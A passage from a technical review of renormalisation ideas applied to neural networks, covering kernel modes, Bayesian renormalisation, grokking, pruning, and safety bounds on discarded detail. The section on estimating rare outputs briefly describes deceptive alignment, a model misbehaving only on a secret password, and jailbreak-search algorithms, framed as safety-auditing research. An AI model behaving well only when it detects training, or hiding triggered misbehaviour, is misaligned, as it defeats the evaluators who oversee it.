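Dependence between discarded and kept modes is a more serious problem. If a discarded mode tends to be large at the same inputs as a kept mode, its noise is concentrated at those inputs, and a single number can't describe it. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues find that the ridge becomes a function of the input, which is equivalent to weighting the squared error more heavily at some inputs than at others. They derive a flow for this weighting when the departure from Gaussian behaviour is small.

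The test case was a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1, where x is a Gaussian number. The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both modes, so the standard theory predicts that the network will learn nothing on average. Integrating out the second mode multiplies the squared error by 1 − (λ₂/σ²)(x² − 1)², where λ₂ is that mode's coefficient in the kernel. This gives less weight to inputs far from zero. Closer to zero, the target looks partly like a straight line with a negative slope, and the renormalised theory predicts that the network will learn one. In simulations with many random training sets of 100 points, the average prediction followed this trend. With λ₂ = 0.1 and σ² = 400, the slope is at most 0.03 in size, while the target's typical size is 11. The effect had to be small because the method requires the discarded mode to be both unlearnable and much weaker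 than the ridge.

Vaintrob suggests modelling the part of a network that an interpretation leaves out as Gaussian noise. In a very wide network, this is correct if the omitted patterns are independent of the explained ones. Otherwise, the noise has to depend on the input. This is the case for sparse autoencoders, since Engels and colleagues could predict much of the autoencoders' error from the activation.

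### Rescaling and interactions

Howard, Jefferson and colleagues coarse-grain repeatedly but omit rescaling, the second half of a renormalisation step. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) adds rescaling for networks whose eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ ∝ 1/k^(1+α), as they do for many real data sets. The target's squared strengths also follow a power law, 1/k^(1+β).

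The mode number k then plays the role that length plays in a magnet. With 100 modes and α = 1, we can integrate out modes 51 to 100 and double the labels of the rest, so that mode 50 becomes mode 100. The eigenvalues change from 1/k² to 4/k², and a change in the units of the output absorbs the factor of 4. The reduced network then looks like the original, except that n/σ², the number of examples divided by the ridge, is four times larger, which makes this ratio a relevant coupling. Rescaling works here only because a power law keeps its form when the labels are multiplied by a constant.

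They then add an interaction between the modes, with strength U. This is a penalty proportional to the square of the total squared error, and it could come from a finite width or from a loss function other than squared error. If the total squared error is A + B, where A comes from the kept modes and B from the discarded ones, its square is A² + 2AB + B². The 2AB term increases the penalty on error in the kept modes, so integrating out the weak modes lowers the effective ridge, whereas in the previous calculation it raised the ridge. The two calculations cover different effects, since Howard, Jefferson and colleagues deal with the noise from a finite training set, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues neglect.

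In an ordinary magnet, each coupling near a fixed point grows or shrinks with a single exponent. U has no single exponent here, because the modes are discrete and the interaction joins them in pairs. Some of its effects scale with the exponent 2β and others with 2β − 1, a range that Peraza Coppola and colleagues call a scaling interval. The interaction is strictly relevant if the whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval is negative. The flow equations also depend explicitly on how far the coarse-graining has gone, so the theory lacks the interacting fixed point that physicists find for many magnets.

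The theory predicts a kind of universality, in which two networks that differ in U become more alike as their training sets grow, and both approach a Gaussian process. U grows as the flow runs from the weakest modes up to the learnability threshold. More data moves the threshold down to weaker modes, so the flow stops sooner and U grows less. In the simplest case, β = 1 + α, U at the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

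They may approach it very slowly, though. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values used in the paper's tests, the Gaussian-process loss falls like n^(−0.17) and the slowest correction like n^(−0.33), so the data must grow by a factor of a million for the correction's relative size to fall tenfold. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that the deviations could be significant at any realistic amount of data. The scaling interval at these values runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so U is neither strictly relevant nor strictly irrelevant in the case they simulated.

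One test simulated the noisy training process for 50 million steps with U = 0.05. The renormalised theory predicted the remaining error in each mode better than either the plain Gaussian process or a first-order correction in U. Its largest mistakes were near the learnability threshold, where fluctuations matter most.

In the second test, Peraza Coppola and colleagues cut the number of training examples from 1,000 to 500. With the other settings unchanged, the errors per mode grew. When they replaced the ridge and U with the values the flow equations gave after halving the number of modes, the smaller system's errors matched those of the larger one on the modes the two shared. This tests the method directly, because the reduced system has to reproduce the coarse behaviour of the full one.

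The evidence for the scaling law is weaker. Above about a million examples, the formula for the loss agrees with a numerical solution of the flow equations, but both come from the same theory. The calculation also assumes a strong ridge, so it can't distinguish training error from error on new examples. It therefore can't describe overfitting, and practical methods for tuning larger models would need a theory that can.

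### Learning as renormalisation run backwards

Kernel modes are a natural scale for a very wide network, but other models may have no fixed kernel. A more general approach starts from the amount of data. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022) developed this idea, and Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023) built a coarse-graining scheme on it in *Bayesian Renormalization*. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over many possible models, and each new observation concentrates it further. Removing observations spreads the probability out again and erases distinctions that only a large data set could support. The equation for this process has the same form as one physicists use for continuous renormalisation, so learning is renormalisation in reverse.

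For example, after 10,000 tosses of a coin, a learner knows the chance of heads to within about 0.005 and can usually distinguish a coin with a 50% chance from one with 52%. If the learner discards all but 100 of the tosses, the uncertainty grows to about 0.05 and one coarse description covers both coins, so the number of observations sets the cutoff.

Fisher information extends this to models with many parameters. It measures how much a model's predictions change when one parameter changes slightly. If a parameter has Fisher information I per observation, the learner needs roughly 1/(Iδ²) observations to determine it to within δ. The coin at 50% has I = 4, so a precision of 0.05 takes about 100 tosses. A parameter with I = 0.0004 would need a million observations for the same precision. Researchers call parameters with large Fisher information stiff and those with little sloppy. As data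 are discarded, the learner loses the ability to determine the sloppy parameters first, just as coarse-graining a magnet removes the shortest-distance detail first.

Berman and colleagues argue that this gives a scale to systems that have no physical distance. In their view, ordinary diffusion, which gradually adds noise, destroys detail indiscriminately, while Bayesian renormalisation first destroys the detail that is hardest to detect.

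In the Gaussian process, this scale agrees with the earlier one. Dividing each strength fₖ by √λₖ gives them all a variance of 1 before training. The Fisher information of mode k is then λₖ/σ² per example, or nλₖ/σ² for the whole training set. The whole-set value exceeds 1 exactly when λₖ is larger than σ²/n, the original learnability threshold, so the sloppy directions are the unlearnable modes.

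Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, turn the idea into a procedure. They choose a cutoff and average over all parameters whose Fisher information lies below it. These parameters then receive the distribution that expresses the most ignorance about them, and the others keep what they learned. Raising the cutoff in steps produces the flow. Howard, Klinger and colleagues calculate it for infinitely wide networks of any depth. For one design with a single hidden layer and a cosine nonlinearity, it coincides with a textbook renormalisation of a physical field with no interactions, and changes only the field's mass. This is good evidence that the scheme generalises the physicist's method, though the example is the easiest kind of field theory. (The next section covers experiments that prune trained networks by Fisher information.)

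The Bayesian schemes also omit the rescaling step, as Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out. Without it, a researcher can rank parameters by how strongly the data constrain them, but can't easily say whether an interaction is relevant in the physicist's sense.

### The distance from a mechanism

None of this work identifies a mechanism in a language model. In this limit, the architecture and the distribution of inputs fix the modes in advance, and training changes only which of them the function contains. For a fully connected network whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the modes are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere, whatever the task. A network in this limit therefore never develops a new feature such as "plural subject". Ringel and colleagues say that real networks rarely reach the limit. They add that an equation simple enough to solve exactly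 would probably amount to a linear model, and linear models have never performed as well as transformers.

Like Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, the modes describe the function a network computes, not how the network computes it. One could in principle expand Pythia-70M's choice between "is" and "are" in modes, but the expansion would not show that attention moves the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause.

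The predictions are also averages over training sets and random starting weights. Ringel and colleagues explain that such theories are solvable only because of this averaging. Similarly, physicists can predict when a typical large logic puzzle becomes easy without being able to solve any particular one. An auditor, however, usually wants to know about one particular trained model.

Greenspan and colleagues also warn that a language model's hierarchy, from lasting topics down to word-by-word grammar, may not match the order of a kernel's eigenvalues. A rule of grammar could be spread over many modes, some above the threshold and some below it.

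A researcher could instead use the modes of a kernel measured after training, when it reflects the features the network has learned. PIRAMID's experiments with the empirical neural tangent kernel do this. But Howard, Jefferson and colleagues hold the kernel fixed while averaging over training sets, and a kernel measured after training depends on the training set. Their formula for the ridge would need a new derivation before it applied to such a kernel.

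## What happens when a trained network is coarse-grained?

Researchers can coarse-grain a trained network without a derivation by choosing a rule, applying it and measuring what is preserved. Most experiments of this kind use small networks, and several use modular addition because researchers already know how networks solve it.

### Merging neurons during grokking

In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly but fails on new ones until much later, when its accuracy on them jumps. The jump looks like a phase transition, so Chen and colleagues tried to calculate its critical exponents by merging neurons in pairs, much as Kadanoff merged spins into blocks.

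Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, to add two numbers modulo 97. Each network saw half of the 9,409 possible sums. Accuracy on the other half rose fastest at epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which they treat as the critical point. Training time plays the role of temperature, the sum of the squared weights that of magnetisation, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, that of a magnetic field.

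Neurons have no positions, so merging neighbours first required a definition of distance:

1. Each neuron gets a number sᵢ, the sum of the squares of its incoming and outgoing weights. This is its "spin".
2. The coupling Jᵢⱼ between two neurons is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to sᵢ and sⱼ. It is large when the two neurons respond to the same inputs and affect the same outputs.
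3. A standard method from graph theory arranges the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones sit close together.

Chen and colleagues then merged neighbours along the line, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. A block's spin is the average of its two members' spins, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their members. They summarised all the couplings with two numbers. K₁ is the average size of the coupling between adjacent neurons, and K₂ is the average size between neurons two places apart. K₁′ and K₂′ are the same averages for the merged line.

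In the Ising chain, algebra gives the rule that turns K into K′. Nobody has such a formula here, so Chen and colleagues fitted one. They measured both pairs of numbers at 13 epochs and 5 strengths of weight decay, which gave 65 data points, and weighted the points near the transition most heavily. The result was

K₁′ = c₁ − 0.45K₁ + 2.72K₂

K₂′ = c₂ + 0.87K₁ + 0.40K₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Two combinations of K₁ and K₂ behave simply under this map. A small change in one grows by a factor of 1.57 at each step, and a small change in the other grows by 1.62 and flips its sign. Since both grow, Chen and colleagues call both directions relevant. They attribute the sign flip to the truncation and ignore it. Each step doubles the scale, so the logarithms of the two factors to base 2, which are 0.65 and 0.69, are the scaling exponents. Standard formulas turn these into five critical exponents,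 which Chen and colleagues compared with direct measurements.

| Exponent | What it describes in the networks | From the fitted map | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How the loss varies between runs near the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| β | How the sum of squared weights changes after the transition | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | How the sum of squared weights varies between runs | 0.438 | 0.480 |
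| ν | How the transition sharpens as the modulus grows | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | How the sum of squared weights responds to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

### How far to trust the fitted map

All five exponents agree to within 10%, but the map rests on very little data. Five of the 65 points carry about 97% of the weight in the fit, and each equation has three unknowns. The measured points also lie close to a single line in the plane of K₁ and K₂, so they barely constrain the map in other directions. The condition number, which measures how much a fit can amplify errors in its data, is 208. Chen and colleagues give no uncertainties for the map or for the exponents calculated from it, and some of those exponents are very sensitive to small changes. For example, γ would fall from 0.44 to 0.14 if the factor of 1.57 were 7% smaller.

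K₁ and K₂ also leave out more than 99% of the neuron pairs. One coupling is enough for the Ising chain because its spins interact only with their neighbours, but here every neuron interacts with every other. The closest 2.5% of pairs are on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5%.

The problem is clearest in the second equation. K₂′ is the average coupling between blocks two places apart, such as the block of neurons 1 and 2 and the block of neurons 5 and 6. The four couplings between these blocks join neurons three, four or five places apart. K₁ and K₂ cover only distances one and two, so neither contributes to K₂′. The fit still gives a relationship, presumably because couplings at all distances change together during training. This relationship is a correlation among trained networks, whereas a renormalisation step would derive K₂′ from the couplings that produce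 it.

Whether both directions are relevant depends on the choice of units. If a block's spin were the sum of its members' spins instead of their average, every block coupling would be four times smaller, the growth factors would be 0.39 and 0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. The sum is a reasonable choice, since the quantity that stands in for magnetisation is also a sum. Physicists choose the units so that the critical point is a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues fitted their map around the transition without showing that a merging step leaves the couplings there unchanged.

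The direct measurements have their own weaknesses. The fits for α, β and γ use three different ranges of epochs, and each covers only about a threefold range of distances from the critical epoch. In a magnet, the quantity used to fit γ peaks at the critical point, but here it peaks at epoch 118, while the critical epoch is 145.

The evidence for ν is the best of the five because it doesn't involve the couplings. Chen and colleagues trained 350 networks on seven moduli, and the accuracy curves fell roughly on top of one another when rescaled with the predicted value of ν. But this test treats the modulus as the size of the system, while merging neurons halves the number of neurons and leaves the modulus unchanged. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the same scaling governs both.

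They also never ran the 250 blocks as a network, so nobody knows whether the coarse version can still add.

### Features from the tangent kernel

A kernel's eigenvalues already put its modes in order, so there is no need to invent positions for neurons. PIRAMID's researchers use one such kernel, the empirical neural tangent kernel, to look for features. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Jennifer Lin, 2025) tests whether the kernel's strongest modes match features that trained networks use. The theory of this kernel covers only networks whose weights barely move in training, so Lin presents the match as an empirical conjecture.

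In a network trained to add modulo 29, the eigenvalues drop sharply after the 56th mode and again after the 112th. The known solution uses waves (sines and cosines) at 14 frequencies, which makes 28 waves for each of the two input numbers, or 56 in all. The first 56 modes matched these almost perfectly. Their overlap with the waves for one input number was 27.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. The next 56 modes matched waves in the sum and the difference of the two numbers. The overlap for the sum, which the network needs to answer, was 26.5.

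These drops are the kind of spectral gap that Greenspan and colleagues expect to mark a network's implicit cutoff. But the first gap was there before training, and Lin traces it to the way the network receives its inputs, so a gap alone does not show that the network has learned anything. The modes in the second group are better evidence of learning, because their match with the sum waves was poor at first and improved during training, most quickly around the start of grokking.

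Lin tested a language model, Gemma-3-270M, on 1,024 short passages from a collection of children's stories. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin calculated the kernel's 25 strongest modes and looked for the one that best indicated each of 14 grammatical properties of the word the model would predict next. The score is the chance that a random example with the property ranks above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Lin compared the results with those from the main directions of variation in the activations. The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties, though often not by much, with 0.99 against 0.96 for nouns and 0.80 against 0.72 for plurals. The comparison may favour the kernel, because the labels describe the model's output and the kernel is built from effects on the output, while the activations carry many other things.

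Lin also notes that the paper's results are correlations. The ablations that PIRAMID describes support a causal role for the modes in the modular-addition networks, but Lin didn't test whether changing the grammatical modes would change Gemma's predictions.

### Groups in a random walk

Lin's method ranks modes but gives no rule for combining them into larger units. The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* proposes one. It treats the kernel as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with fixed probabilities. The states could be inputs or weights. From each state, the process is more likely to move to states that are similar under the kernel. It therefore seldom leaves a group of similar states, and each such group becomes one variable in the coarse description.

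The eigenvalues of the chain show how many traps there are. Suppose the states form two equal groups, and the walker switches groups with a probability of 1% per step. The largest eigenvalue of any such chain is 1, and here the second is 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98, which corresponds to a memory of about 50 steps. If every other eigenvalue is below 0.3, then after a step or two the only information left about where the walker started is its group, so the two groups are a good summary. If the eigenvalues run 1, 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 and so on, no number of groups stands out. A clear spectral gap therefore gives the number of groups, and without one a summary by groups isn't valid.

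An existing algorithm, PCCA+, finds groups of states and allows a state to belong partly to several. It also gives the probabilities of moving between groups, which form a smaller Markov chain that the analyst can coarse-grain again. Each level is therefore calculated from the one below, unlike separately trained dictionaries. The post lists fixed points and universality as open questions.

The proposal has at least two difficulties. First, kernel entries can be negative but probabilities can't. One remedy in the post is to take absolute values, but then two inputs that pull the weights in exactly opposite directions would count as close neighbours. Second, some features aren't groups of inputs. The 56 modes before Lin's first gap are waves that rise and fall across all the inputs, and sorting the inputs into a few traps would not reproduce them. For a gap to indicate traps, the eigenvalues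 above it must also be close to 1.

The post suggests that the couplings between weights look like a "hairball" because they average over many kinds of input, and a weight may be coupled to different weights on each kind. It proposes a good test of this idea, which is to group the inputs, recompute the couplings within each group, and see whether clearer blocks appear. The post reports no results from this test.

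### Removing weights with low Fisher information

A pruning experiment tests coarse-graining more directly, by removing parameters and measuring how well the network still works. In their 2023 paper on Bayesian renormalisation, Berman and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers and reconstruct the images from those numbers. They calculated the Fisher information of each of the 15,680 weights in the compressing layer and set every weight whose Fisher information was below a cutoff to zero. They left the reconstructing layer unchanged.

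The autoencoder still worked well after more than half of those weights were removed. The Fisher values had a gap near 0.1. Up to that gap, the Fisher rule did less damage than removing the smallest weights or random ones, but soon after it, the rule did more damage than removing the smallest weights. Berman and colleagues interpret this sharp change as the boundary between irrelevant and relevant parameters. However, they raised the cutoff in steps of 0.125, so the evidence for the advantage below the gap comes from only the first step or two. Many of the removable weights presumably belong to pixels near the edge of the image, which are black in almost every digit, so these weights can be found without a theory of scale.

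A wider comparison gave evidence against the original rule. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, pruned a small fully connected network and a small vision transformer, each trained on two image datasets, with five random seeds. Pruning by Fisher information alone did worse than pruning by weight size in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, and much worse in the transformer.

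The reason is that Fisher information concerns only small changes in a weight, while pruning moves the weight all the way to zero. To first approximation, the change in the model is the distance

d = √I × |θ|,

where I is the weight's Fisher information and θ is its value. Suppose one weight has I = 4 and θ = 0.01, so d = 0.02, and another has I = 0.01 and θ = 1, so d = 0.1. Pruning by Fisher information removes the second weight first, although removing it changes the model more. Pruning by size would go wrong in the opposite case of a large weight that hardly affects the output. The combined rule beat both in all four tests, and more exact versions of the distance often improved it only negligibly.

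Bayesian renormalisation can use Fisher information as a scale only when the parameters have comparable units. In the calculation for wide networks, physicists first rescale every mode to have a variance of 1. Trained weights have no such common unit, and doubling a weight's unit quadruples its Fisher information without changing the network.

Like mean ablation, pruning also leaves the remaining connections unadjusted, and the pruned network, though smaller, is no easier for a person to read.

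### Power laws in the weights

Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, looks for scale structure in the weight matrices. For a layer with weight matrix W and N rows, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N measure how strongly the layer amplifies different input directions. In many trained layers, the number of large eigenvalues λ falls off as a power law, λ^(−α). Based on hundreds of models and thousands of layers, Martin reports that the best layers often have α near 2, and offers a renormalisation argument for why 2 should be special.

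The argument groups the eigenvalues into bands of equal ratio, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100, and adds up the eigenvalues in each band. If their density is Cλ^(−α), the totals are:

| α | Band 1–10 | Band 10–100 | Band 100–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9C | 0.09C | 0.009C |
| 2 | 2.3C | 2.3C | 2.3C |
| 1.5 | 4.3C | 13.7C | 43.2C |

At α = 2, every band contributes equally, a case physicists call marginal. Above 2, the strongest directions add little to the total. Below 2, a few of them dominate it, which Martin associates with overfitting.

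The arithmetic is correct, but α = 2 is special only because the argument adds up the eigenvalues themselves. Adding their squares would make the bands equal at α = 3. Martin's theory of layer quality contains terms of both kinds, and the argument keeps only the first. Scale invariance alone can't pick out α = 2 because, as Martin acknowledges, any power law looks the same at every scale. Martin also says that counting scales this way doesn't prove that a fixed point exists, and calls the claim about α empirical.

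The theory's coarse-graining step rescales the eigenvalues so that they average 1, then keeps the largest ones down to the point where their product is 1. With eigenvalues of 2.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, it keeps the first three and deletes the last direction from the weight matrix. Martin reports that this truncation preserves test accuracy when α is near 2. That result supports the truncation rule but gives little evidence about whether training is a renormalisation flow.

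Martin tracked a three-layer network as it learned to classify digits. The exponent approached 2 as test accuracy rose to its peak, at around a million steps. It dropped below 2 only after accuracy had begun to fall, so in this run it was a late sign of overfitting. Another measure, the number of eigenvalues too large to be random after shuffling the weights, rose as soon as accuracy started to drop.

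The measurements support a correlation between α near 2 and good layers, but they don't establish that the value causes good performance, or that renormalisation explains it. Martin proposes a training method, WW-PGD, that pushes layers towards the target state. If it reliably improved accuracy on new data, that would be much stronger evidence than fitted exponents.

### Data with a known hierarchy

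Each of these methods needs an independent check. Chen and colleagues used directly measured exponents, Lin used grammatical labels, and the pruning experiments used the network's own performance. All these checks can pass even when the coarse description divides the network in the wrong places. Modular addition has a known solution, but no hierarchy of coarse and fine structure for a renormalisation method to find.

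Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, built synthetic data based on percolation clusters. In percolation theory, sites on a grid are filled at random, and neighbouring filled sites form clusters. At a critical density, clusters of all sizes appear, and their sizes follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, had already used such clusters to model natural data and explain why a network's error falls as a power law when the model or the data set grows.

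The new version adds hidden variables. Each point in a cluster starts in its own group. The procedure then adds the links between neighbouring points one at a time, in random order, and each link merges two groups. Every group, including the single points, receives a random number. For each point, the network must predict the sum of the random numbers of all the groups that point has belonged to, divided by the square root of the number of those groups. In a cluster of 200,000 points, a typical point belongs to about 560 groups.

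Researchers know in advance what a correct coarse-graining of a network trained on these data should look like. The variable for a group of 100,000 points affects the average error 100 times as much as the variable for a group of 1,000 in the same cluster. A good method should therefore keep the variables for the large groups, discard those for the small ones and leave a predictable amount of error.

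Brill and Carlson trained networks with three MLP blocks on one cluster and on many. On the single cluster, the network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 51% for a linear model. But copying the value of the nearest known point also explained 94%, even though that method contains no groups. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a description has found the right variables.

Linear readouts recovered the hidden numbers more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage shrank for large groups, perhaps because their numbers are easy to read from a point's position. The readouts were almost equally accurate in every block, so Brill and Carlson found no sign that the network works through the hierarchy layer by layer. This is evidence against treating depth as scale, though it comes from a very shallow network.

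The readouts show that the network contains information about the groups, but testing whether it uses that information would require interventions. The data also differ from text. Each point is a list of numbers with a single number as its answer, and the hierarchy consists only of categories within categories, without anything like the way words combine into sentences. Brill and Carlson suggest testing whether sparse autoencoders split and absorb features when trained on these networks. Because the true groups are known, the test could distinguish a feature that the autoencoder has wrongly divided from a real subdivision in the data.

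## When is it safe to ignore the fine detail?

Because the true structure of Brill and Carlson's synthetic data is known, a researcher can work out in advance how much error to expect from discarding the small groups. Nobody has that knowledge for a language model, so anyone who describes one by a few coarse variables needs another reason to believe that the discarded part won't matter, especially if the aim is to show that the model is safe.

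Greenspan and colleagues want that reason to be a bound. Write the state of the network as a coarse part c, which the description keeps, and a fine part d, which it discards. Let X be the chosen observable. The bound is

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for any two values d and d′ of the fine part within a stated range. Suppose X is the logarithm of the odds that a model refuses a dangerous request. With ε = 0.1, no change in the fine part could shift those odds by more than about 10%. A coarse-graining with such a bound has separation of scales. The range has to be part of the bound, because pushing almost any direction in a network far enough beyond its usual values will change the output.

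The strict version is the paper's ideal. Its minimum requirement is that, given the coarse description, the fine part is unlikely to change X by much. The paper's title refers to worst-case guarantees, but this minimum doesn't provide one, because the probability depends on how often each value of the fine part occurs, and an attacker can choose inputs that make a rare value common.

### Shielding one level from the next

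A renormalisation flow is a series of descriptions, so the same property has to hold at each step. Greenspan and colleagues call this hierarchical conditional independence. Once we know the coarse variables at one level, the finer variables below them should carry no further information about the large-scale behaviour.

The chain of spins meets this requirement exactly. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so if we know those two, also knowing s₂ doesn't help us predict s₄, s₅ or any later spin. After the first decimation, the same is true of s₃ if we know s₁ and s₅. Physicists usually ensure this property by keeping interactions local.

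The bound above applies only once we know the coarse variables, so it covers only fine changes that leave them unchanged. If we hold s₂ up and leave its neighbours free, the average of s₃ rises from 0 to 0.76 at K = 1. In a network, a fine detail in one layer can alter a coarse feature in the next, so a guarantee that is useful for safety must also cover such effects.

### Why an average falls short

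Suppose a description discards 1,000 components, each of which shifts the output up or down by at most 0.01. If the directions are independent, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3. If they all point the same way, the total could reach 10, which is the strict bound. The estimate of 0.3 is valid only if the directions are independent.

Even a slight dependence between components makes the smaller figure wrong. If any two components agree 55% of the time instead of 50%, the typical total is 3.2. Measuring the total on ordinary inputs would reveal a dependence that is always present, but not one that appears rarely. If the directions all align on one input in a billion and are independent on the rest, the average squared shift is still 0.1, because the rare input adds only 100 divided by a billion. Circuit faithfulness scores are also averages over a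 dataset, so they miss such cases too.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing a scheme by perturbing the discarded directions and checking that the observable barely changes. In this example, a random perturbation would typically change it about 32 times less than the worst one. The test is worth running, but it should include a search for the most harmful perturbation as well as random noise. In a nonlinear network, no search is certain to find that perturbation.

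Renormalisation could do better than adding up the worst cases if the influence of finer detail shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the discarded components are sorted into bands from coarsest to finest, where the coarsest band can shift the output by at most 0.1 in total and each finer band by at most half as much as the one before. Together, the bands can then shift the output by at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, however many there are and even if they all shift it in the same direction. Finer bands usually hold more components, so each component's influence has to shrink faster than the number of components per band grows.

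In a wide network, finer modes roughly tend to contribute less to the ridge. With eigenvalues of 1/k², modes 16 to 31 add about half as much as modes 8 to 15, although the ridge is itself an average. Sparse autoencoders look less promising, because Engels and colleagues found that part of their error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant while dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude.

### Estimating very rare outputs

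If the dangerous cases are one in a billion, ordinary testing will probably miss them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs than it would take to see the event. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings or random English words. The event was the model giving one particular token as its top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model about 4 billion times on each kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

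Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its last token is one that occurs once in 100 million inputs. If we sample this token half the time, the model misbehaves in half the runs. Weighting each of these runs by 10⁻⁸/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the ratio of the true frequency to the sampled one, gives the correct average, 10⁻⁸. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the event more likely. One version of their method changes each position separately and did best on the smaller models. The second version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and borrows from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training. It did best on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations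 of tokens.

Activation extrapolation works without finding the event. The main version records the model's final activation on n random inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. With n = 65,536, this gives more than 4 billion artificial activations, enough to detect events with a probability of one in a billion. The assumption is a case of the presumption of independence, and it fails if the parts are dependent despite being uncorrelated.

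Importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by extrapolation. A simpler version of extrapolation, which fits a Gaussian curve, barely beat guessing the same number every time. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of the other tokens. An auditor who already knew those probabilities would have little need for these methods, so they would probably be less accurate in real use.

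They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only when someone can find an input that produces the behaviour. Consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Searching for an input with a given hash is hopeless, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Searching would fail in much the same way for a model that misbehaves only when given a secret password.

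The hardest case they discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They suggest constructing an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimating the probability of a catastrophe under it. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. Their experiments were much simpler. They drew every input token independently and studied single output tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas safety researchers worry about long plans and actions.

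*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends the earlier methods by searching the activations of trained transformers instead of their input text, which is hard to search because it is discrete. The paper presents its method as a diagnostic, not a defence, and notes that finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are. Another extension is cumulant propagation, the Alignment Research Center's method for predicting a network's average output from its weights. It does particularly well on rare outputs because it can assign probabilities to events that never appear in a sample, but its guarantees cover only random networks with simple input distributions.

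Even a perfect estimate would fall short of the bound that Greenspan and colleagues want. At one failure per billion inputs, a service that answers a billion requests a day fails about once a day, and an attacker needs only one failing input.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers outside the renormalisation programme have also defined when a simple description of a complicated system is valid. In causal abstraction, it is valid if interventions have the same effects in the simple description as in the detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model of the network and a model of the proposed explanation. Each variable in the explanation corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and a rule translates the group's values into the value of that variable.

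In one explanation of subject-verb agreement, the subject determines a variable called "number", which determines the verb. A researcher who proposes that certain features in the network carry the number can test this with an interchange intervention, running the network on "The girl" but setting those features to the values they have on "The girls". The explanation predicts "have" rather than "has". In an exact abstraction, the network agrees with the explanation for every permitted intervention.

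Geiger and colleagues show that any such simplification combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one (such as treating "Dallas" and "Houston" as "Texas"). They also extend the theory to features that overlap in the same neurons, which earlier versions couldn't handle. This matters for language models, where superposition would make overlap normal.

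An exact abstraction has no error to bound, but a trained network is unlikely to fit one. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes, work on large models aims at approximate causal abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network does what the explanation predicts. If 95 of 100 swaps match, we don't know how badly the other five failed, or what happens on inputs outside the test. We could measure the largest error instead of the average, but then we would again have to search for the worst case.

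Causal abstraction also has no notion of scale. It can show that one explanation is a valid simplification of a network, but it doesn't order explanations from fine to coarse. Greenspan and colleagues say that renormalisation would add the scale, a flow from one abstraction to the next, and quantitative bounds on when each holds. Both approaches benefit from access to the network's internals. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

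### Self-contained levels

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an account closer to renormalisation, because it concerns whole hierarchies of levels. (This is a different Geiger, and Rosas is also a co-author of the agenda.) It uses software as its model. The program's level is self-contained in the sense that when a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, and not on the state of individual electrons in the transistors.

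Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of self-containment, or closure. A level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic detail would. It has causal closure if interventions on its variables are enough to guarantee outcomes for its other variables. It has computational closure if the computation at that level is contained in a coarse-graining of the computation below. Computationally closed levels form a nested hierarchy, which they regard as a blueprint of how the system works.

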